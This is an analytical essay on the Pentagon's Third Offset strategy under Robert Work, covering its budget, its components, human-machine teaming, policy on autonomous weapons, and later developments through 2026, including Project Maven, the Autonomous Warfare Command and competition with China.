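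According to NDU Press (2016), the five components of Work's offset came from that study and one on autonomy produced the same year by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board's members told Work they believed AI had reached an inflection point, though they couldn't prove it. Work was also encouraged that the Strategic Capabilities Office, the department's reviews of its weapons programmes and the long-range study agreed 70 to 75 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all three served the same leaders and studied the same problem. The board's hunch was a good one, however. In March 2016 Google's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players by four games to one, several years earlier than Work and his colleagues had expected.

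The reported budget of $18 billion over five years is correct. Welby (2016), in *Third Offset Technology Strategy*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon was asking for $3.6 billion in fiscal 2017 and $18 billion over the five-year plan. The first figure was well under 1 per cent of that year's defence request, which came to about $583 billion. Welby could make only part of the spending public:

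| Purpose | Request over five years |
|---|---|
| Weapons for surface strikes and air combat | more than $3 billion |
| Submarines and other undersea systems | more than $3 billion |
| Human-machine teaming and groups of cheaper, cooperating systems | nearly $3 billion |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | more than $1.7 billion |
| War games, new concepts and demonstrations | more than $500 million |
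| Defending and dispersing forces and bases | nearly $500 million |

These lines add up to about $12 billion, and the remaining roughly $6 billion has no public breakdown. Human-machine teaming, which Work called the "big idea", received about a sixth of the total, slightly less than either missiles or submarines. Some of the electronic-warfare money also went to systems that learn, and the secret part may have included more money for them. But judging by the public figures, the Third Offset was largely a programme for improving conventional weapons.

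### The five components

At a CNAS conference in December 2015, Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, went through the components one by one:

1. Learning machines find patterns in large amounts of data, or respond when people would be too slow. Work's example was a jet that meets an unfamiliar radar or radio signal. In the past, the crew brought a recording home and specialists eventually devised a response. Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aimed to find one during the flight.
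2. Human-machine collaboration helps a person decide. The helmet of an F-35 pilot displays a single picture that a computer has assembled from sensors all around the aircraft.
3. Assisted human operations help a person carry out a task. Work compared them to the warning a car gives when it drifts out of its lane, and he expected infantry to wear electronics loaded with combat apps. He left the question of biologically "enhanced" soldiers for a later debate.
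4. Human-machine combat teaming puts crewed and uncrewed systems in the same fight. The Army had designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to operate together, and Work wanted one commander to be able to direct a whole swarm.
5. Network-enabled autonomous weapons share information and keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb to find its target without GPS.

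Several of these examples were already flying and did not depend on recent progress in AI. Under learning machines, Work also mentioned Israel's Iron Dome, which predicts where each incoming rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground, a task that requires fast calculation but no learning. He also described the weapons in the fifth component inconsistently, calling them "semi-autonomous" at one point and "autonomous" at another, although a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Welby used "semi-autonomous" and described weapons that coordinate with one another when they have lost contact with their operators.

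### A missile attack, step by step

Work's best illustration of the components working together in a battle network is an attack on a group of warships with two seven-missile salvos. Each step in the attack replaces something slower.

One missile in the first salvo flies high and observes how the ships defend themselves. It detects a defence that is not in its library, perhaps a new kind of jamming, and reports it over the network. This is the fifth component, a networked weapon that also serves as a sensor. A learning machine compares the report with its existing data and proposes a response. The mission commander considers the proposal and adjusts the plan, which is human-machine collaboration. New instructions go into the software of the next seven missiles before launch.

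The other two components play smaller roles, which Work did not spell out. Combat teaming could involve an uncrewed aircraft that flies with the attacking force and scouts for it. Assisted operations could involve a headset that guides a sailor through reprogramming a launcher.

Work gave no times, but an invented example shows where the savings lie. Suppose the missiles travel 250 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour, so that each salvo is in the air for about 17 minutes. The total delay before a corrected salvo can leave is

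T = t(report) + t(analysis) + t(decision) + t(update).

If the report takes a few seconds, the analysis two minutes, the commander's decision five minutes and the software update one minute, the second salvo can leave a little over eight minutes after the discovery. Under the old method, the analysis would have lasted at least until the crew got home, and often much longer. Nearly all the time saved therefore comes from faster analysis. Removing the commander would save only five more minutes, compared with the hours or days already saved, so Work could keep a person in charge of an attack like this with little delay.

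The chain can fail if jamming blocks the scout's message or if the machines cannot read one another's data. Work told JFQ (2017) that common data standards were critical for this reason. An enemy who knows that the missiles learn could also stage a false defence so that they learn the wrong thing. Work admitted that many people in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could perfect and protect such a network, but he thought it was possible if engineers built in the protection from the start.

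### What chess teams can and can't show

Work used chess to explain why people should stay in the network. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters and a chess supercomputer. Kasparov later credited the amateurs' method of working with their computers. *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015) calls the military version of such teams "centaur warfighting", after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse.

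By the time Work told this story it was ten years old, and chess engines had improved enormously. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while leading engines now stand above 3,500 on the lists that rank computers. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but under the standard formula a player who is D points stronger can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is about 97 per cent for a gap of 600 points. A person who overrules an engine of that strength will usually make the move worse. Correspondence chess, whose international federation lets players consult engines, gives the human partner far more time, and its top tournaments now end almost entirely in draws. Perfect play may well lead to a draw anyway, so this doesn't prove that people contribute nothing. It does mean that they can rarely turn their contribution into a win.

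A simple model explains why the advantage disappeared. Suppose a machine gives the right answer with probability m and a person with probability h, and their mistakes are independent. The person sees both answers and makes the final choice. When exactly one answer is right, the person picks it with probability q. The team then does better than the machine alone only if

q > m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)].

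For a person who is right 70 per cent of the time, the threshold rises steeply as the machine improves:

| Machine's accuracy | How often the person must resolve a disagreement correctly |
|---|---|
| 70% | more than 50% |
| 90% | more than 79% |
| 99% | more than 98% |

The person only has to do better than chance when the machine is an equal partner, but if the machine is far stronger, almost every correction the person makes is a mistake and the team would do better without them.

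Experiments outside chess fit this pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone. Teams lost most on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something. They tended to beat both partners when the person was the stronger one, and to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most used AI much weaker than today's.

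Stronger AI has not solved the problem. In a study released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group without them. This was partly because users often left out information the model needed. Trained officers would presumably do better than untrained participants, but the study suggests that a good machine and a sensible person don't necessarily make a good team.

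Work argued at the Reagan forum that war is different because automated systems rely on old data, whereas a thinking enemy keeps changing strategy. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so an engine that is superb today will still be superb tomorrow. In war, an enemy's trick could suddenly make a reliable machine unreliable, and a person who noticed might rescue the situation. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it depends on their noticing in time. It also doesn't justify using the 2005 tournament as evidence, and AlphaGo, which Work cited in Brussels as proof of progress, won without a human partner. The case for human judgement in war has to rest on the differences between war and chess. People may also want a human to be responsible for killing, even where a machine would make fewer mistakes.

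### Who decides to fire

In Brussels in 2016, Work said that humans would always make the "decisions on lethal force, period". A few sentences later he described 60 missiles approaching at once, too many for a person to sort out. In that case, he said, "The human will make the decision, but the machine protects."

Arithmetic supports Work's case for delegating missile defence to machines. At the Reagan forum, he had spoken of missiles arriving at Mach 6, which is roughly 1.8 kilometres a second at high altitude. If a defender detects 60 of them at a distance of 200 kilometres, they arrive in about 110 seconds, leaving less than two seconds for each. A person can't examine every missile and choose an interceptor for it in that time. Work could therefore insist on a human decision in the attack on the warships, where it added only a few minutes, and delegate in missile defence, where it would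 take up most of the available time.

His two statements are compatible if "the decision" means switching the system on and setting its rules. The person then decides in advance about a class of targets, and the machine chooses among them. That seems acceptable for missiles, which have nobody on board, but a machine may mistake something else for a missile. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The people supervising the Patriots had little time or reason to disagree with the system. A Defense Science Board review found that it worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

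Work also expected authoritarian governments to automate more fully because they distrust their own people, and he quoted Russia's chief of staff on the prospect of completely robotic units. At a *Washington Post* forum in March 2016, he said the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how best to compete. This makes "always" sound more like a policy Washington could revise. If machine speed wins battles, Work's reasoning about missile defence could extend to other fights in which a human decision takes too long.

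The Pentagon's written rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is looser than Work's promise. Scharre led the group that drafted the original version, issued in 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It allows autonomous weapons, defined as those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, if they pass realistic testing and legal review. Most also need approval from senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before formal development and again before they enter service, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that approval for urgent military need.

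The directive exempts some systems from the senior review, including human-supervised defences that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, as long as the machine targets objects and not people. This exemption fits Work's example of the 60 missiles almost exactly. In Brussels he also ruled out a weapon that surveys a group of people on a battlefield and picks one to shoot. The directive does not ban such a weapon, but it would have to go through the full review.

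## What became of the offset after 2017

Work left the Pentagon in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, chaired Work's Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel only once. The panel met for the last time in June or July 2018, and the Breakfast Club, another of his committees, also closed. The Third Offset name was already falling out of use. James Mattis, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2017, dropped it but kept some of the ideas. He told General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Third Offset was a method for getting new capabilities, and that strategies would have to come later.

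Gentile and colleagues attribute the committees' end partly to success, since Work's ideas had become official policy and no longer needed insurgents to promote them. Kathryn Harris, one of the participants they interviewed, said the panel had worked itself out of a job. The committees may also have ended because they depended on Work, which would fit the timing equally well.

The same study sets three tests for the Third Offset: whether the Pentagon adopted its ideas, whether it brought the department closer to Silicon Valley, and whether it offset Chinese and Russian capabilities. It concludes that the strategy passed the first two and that it was too early to judge the third. The Pentagon sponsored the study, which relies heavily on interviews with Work and the people around him, who had reasons to remember the effort favorably. The research ended in November 2020, so it does not cover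 the six years since.

### Whether the Pentagon adopted the ideas

RAND's main evidence is the National Defense Strategy of January 2018. In its public summary, Mattis said that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism", was now the country's primary security concern. He called China a strategic competitor, the term the White House had avoided in 2014, and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Work regards the strategy as essentially the Third Offset. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon strategy official at the time, told the RAND team that the strategy would not have been possible without the Third Offset, though he thought it was broader and less focused on technology.

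Work certainly had the chance to influence the strategy, because he stayed on as Mattis's deputy for six months. Greg Grant, the aide who directed Work's panel, said in Manea (2025), *Interview with Greg Grant*, that much of it came out of conversations between Work and Mattis. But Gentile and colleagues concede that nobody can show a direct link and that the shift might have happened anyway. China's military build-up and Russia's seizure of Crimea gave any administration reason to worry about great powers, and President Trump had campaigned on confronting China.

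Smaller changes are easier to trace. Work moved some of the services' war-gaming money into a common fund, and anyone who wanted a share had to post preliminary findings in a shared archive. The services had previously kept their results to themselves. Grant also recalls slipping a line about the Army's 19th-century role in coastal defence into a speech by Hagel. He says it gave cover to officers who wanted the Army to sink ships with land-based missiles, an idea that American land forces have since taken up.

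The best-documented link to the offset is Project Maven, because Work set it up himself in an April 2017 memo. Grant remembers the Pentagon's other AI projects as "hobby projects" with no real outcome, and says Work wanted something troops could use. Maven began with drone video. Scharre (2026), in *Foreign Affairs*, describes its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and now includes large language models. During the American and Israeli war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used AI to rank targets and assemble strike packages while aircraft were already in the air. This is close to what Work meant by human-machine collaboration.

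Shanahan founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to spread AI through the department. The evidence linking it to the offset is the testimony of one participant, Harris. At the only panel meeting Shanahan chaired, members briefed him on Maven and on why AI should be a priority, and Harris believes the centre grew out of the conversations that followed. The Pentagon folded it into a new Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022.

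The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, was linked to the Third Offset through its people. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, Work was vice chair, and Work's former aide Ylli Bajraktari ran the staff. Its final report in 2021 warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025. Schmidt and Bajraktari then started a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which revived the word "offset" in a 2022 report called *Offset-X*. The sequel, *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, 2025), lists Work among the think tank's advisers. These links show that Work's circle kept making the argument, but not that the Pentagon acted on it.

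Frank Kendall had the power to act on the Third Offset, as the Pentagon's acquisition chief under Work and later as Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025. In ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, recorded in March 2026, he said of the strategy that "we never finished the job". Work had told his colleagues that it would be about robots, and Kendall replied that this "doesn't tell you what to build". The team settled on a formula of longer range, larger numbers at an affordable cost, and autonomy. Kendall later backed the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a class of uncrewed jets, several of which one fighter pilot would control. Grant sees an echo of the Third Offset in that programme, and Kendall's role in both connects them directly.

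Replicator was the most ambitious attempt to buy autonomous systems in quantity. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023, aiming to field several thousand cheap systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in numbers. Scharre writes that it yielded only hundreds. Replicator has an institutional link to the Third Offset because the Defense Innovation Unit, the permanent successor to DIUx, managed it. Otherwise the connection rests on similar aims, which the war in Ukraine could have suggested independently by 2023.

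The same caution applies to the Autonomous Warfare Command that Pete Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and would combine buying drones with using them in combat. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would contribute a component. Hegseth also announced new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

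The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to bring it to an initial working state. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) describes a 30 November memo from the team's leaders. They said the Pentagon had approved the command's mission. They also set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's powers and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the leaders noted that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

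The mission includes "winning the cost exchange", the problem Work and Brimley raised about interceptors. Owen West, who leads Project Agincourt, previously directed the Defense Innovation Unit. But Hegseth cited Ukraine as his reason, and neither his reported remarks nor the memo mentions the Third Offset. He had also closed Marshall's old office the year before. The proposal matters to Work's case mainly because it deals with organisation, which Krepinevich's definition of a military-technical revolution requires and which earlier drone programmes left largely unchanged.

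The Army offers a less encouraging example. DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (2026) reports that in September 2026 four members of Congress from both parties objected to the Army's decision to end one airborne battalion's specialised drone mission and return the unit to ordinary infantry work. The mission drew on lessons from Ukraine. Money is no longer the main constraint. The Cipher Brief puts the 2026 budget for autonomous military systems at $13.4 billion, whereas Welby's public request for human-machine teaming in 2016 was less than $3 billion over five years. The categories differ, but not enough to explain the gap.

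### Access to commercial technology

DIUx became permanent in August 2018, when Shanahan, who had let Work's panel lapse, removed "experimental" from its name. Gentile and colleagues treat this as a sign of success but admit that none of its projects was the kind of leap that "offset" suggests. Kendall is harsher, and told ChinaTalk that he wasn't aware of much from the unit that had reached the forces. He argued that new equipment gets there only if one of the services wants it enough to pay for it. Kendall ran the conventional buying system that DIUx was meant to bypass, so he is hardly neutral, but Replicator's shortfall supports his argument.

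In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop working on Maven. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Robert Work criticised the company for leaving Maven while running an AI research centre in China. Palantir and other contractors continued the project. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

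The dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has gone further. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that it began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios, which described such designations as extremely rare, asked 14 large defence contractors what they would do. Northrop Grumman said it would not continue a small pilot with Claude, and Leidos said it was prepared to adjust its software to match government policy.

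In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

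That reasoning could apply to almost any company that keeps updating an AI model after selling access to it. It is also in some tension with Work's position, because one of the limits Anthropic wanted, on autonomous weapons, is close to his promise in Brussels that humans would always make decisions on lethal force. The government might well accept the substance of such a limit, since it has its own directive on the subject, but still refuse to let a supplier write it into a contract.

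The Pentagon has far better access to commercial technology than it did in 2014. Scharre reports that it has put large language models on its classified and unclassified networks for three million people, and that more than a million have used them. RAND's favourable verdict on access has held up. But the department has no settled agreement with the companies about who decides how it may use their technology.

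### The balance with China and Russia

Gentile and colleagues declined to judge whether the Third Offset had offset anything, but they observed that it had produced no offsetting capabilities during its short life. Grant told Manea that parity itself is a "danger zone", which sets a demanding standard for success. In a war over Taiwan, China could gather its whole force close to home, while the United States would have to cross the Pacific and use a few vulnerable bases.

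A simple model from the First World War, by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, shows why equal technology would not be enough. If every weapon on each side can aim at any weapon on the other, a force's fighting strength is

q × N²,

where N is the number of weapons and q is the effectiveness of each. A side with half as many weapons therefore needs each of them to be four times as effective just to break even. The model ignores surprise, concealment and supply, but it captures Grant's worry about fighting outnumbered without a technical edge.

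By Work's account, China had been running an offset of its own. In Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS’ Work on China’s Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages*, from June 2018, he said China used espionage to develop weapons faster, planned to cripple the systems that hold American forces together ("system destruction"), and meant to attack first with enough missiles to overwhelm defences. In *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game*, published by CNAS in 2019, Work and Grant added two more parts: secret weapons held back for wartime, and an effort to lead the world in AI and then use that lead militarily. If they were right, the Third Offset was mainly a late response to China's own offset.

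The evidence on AI models suggests a narrow American lead. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard at 2.7 per cent, down from 17 per cent in 2023. Arena ranks models by users' votes on their answers, so it is a poor guide to military value. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer lag, of six to seven months, in cybersecurity, which is closer to military work.

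Elbaum attributes much of the narrowing to distillation, in which an engineer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The method requires only access to the strong model's output, and it reduces the need for the advanced chips that American export controls keep from China. To show how cheap it can be, Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford model that cost $600, against $82,000 for training Meta's Llama. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the $600 paid only for the last step. The Stanford team started from Llama, which Meta had already trained, and took the answers from an OpenAI model.

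A distilled copy also lags behind the original, and a company can slow distillation by restricting access to its model. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside AI companies and get exclusive use of important new models before their public release. Scharre thinks such measures might extend a three-month lead to 18 months. He adds that export controls also matter because a military needs computing power to run AI on a large scale, even if it has copied the model. But a lead helps the Pentagon only if it can put a model to use before the copy appears.

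The United States is behind in drones. The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for hobby drones, from which small military drones derive, and even American-made models often contain Chinese parts. Scharre writes that Ukraine makes four million drones a year while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. The Pentagon has committed just over $1 billion to its Drone Dominance programme, which is to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, at about $3,000 each. Russia has also kept improving its drones. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article, describes a Russian reconnaissance drone that can now detect, identify and track targets by machine vision, and argues that constraints drove this kind of innovation.

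The war with Iran supplied the figure that was missing from Work and Brimley's argument about interceptors, namely the price of the attacking weapon. Scharre gives $35,000 for an Iranian Shahed drone, or $7,000 by some recent estimates. If the defender fires one interceptor at each drone, it spends the following amounts for every dollar the attacker spends:

| Interceptor | Price | Shahed at $35,000 | Shahed at $7,000 |
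|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | $114 | $571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.57 | $17.86 |
| Merops | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.14 |

Cheap interceptors can therefore nearly solve the cost problem of defending against slow drones, if the United States can make enough of them. They don't help against ballistic missiles. By Scharre's count, American forces used about half of their Patriot missiles and between 50 and 80 per cent of their THAAD interceptors in the first months of the war. Replacing them will take years, and the shortage benefits China.

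Scharre, who led CNAS's research on robotic warfare after Work and Brimley's report, concludes that a third offset "will not work" because the United States has no clear advantage in drones or AI and cannot gain one. He is partly arguing against a stronger claim than Work's, since Work had said by 2017 that autonomy would not bring another 40 years of superiority. Scharre's remedy, a small lead and faster adoption, resembles Work's hope that the United States could be a "fast leader", though they disagree about whether that should still be called an offset. GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is more confident and thinks the United States keeps a distinct advantage in innovation. But he worries that Beijing can impose a national priority from the top.

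In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler uses the case of autonomous drones to examine eight bottlenecks to adoption. These include a culture shaped by decades of superiority, slow budgeting and buying, a weakened industrial base, dependence on Chinese components and the technical limits of autonomy. He finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran but did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights.

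Steckler thinks a major war with China would remove many of these obstacles, but possibly too late. Factories would need time to expand, and the services would have to rewrite their doctrine and retrain their units while fighting. He warns against cutting tests and oversight to save time, because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. Drones are among the hardest systems to adopt. Software alone should spread faster, judging by the million users of the Pentagon's language models.

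Grant's recent experience supports only one of the two claims in Work's case. After two years of visits to Ukrainian front-line units, he told Manea he was "100% convinced" that the war would be a defining battle, the kind of event that Work and Brimley expected to reveal a revolution. But he credits Russia with an advantage over NATO's armies because it has spent years learning to fight this way.

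Work is also pessimistic. In March 2026 he told Semafor that he saw a warning sign in a report that Iran had damaged two American radar installations worth half a billion dollars each, apparently because nobody had put air defences around them. He said he had worried about a future that combined good surveillance with guided munitions, and that the United States "is not ready for that future". He also complained that the Middle East was again distracting Washington while China pressed ahead with AI, hypersonic missiles, cyber warfare and space, and said the United States was not keeping up.
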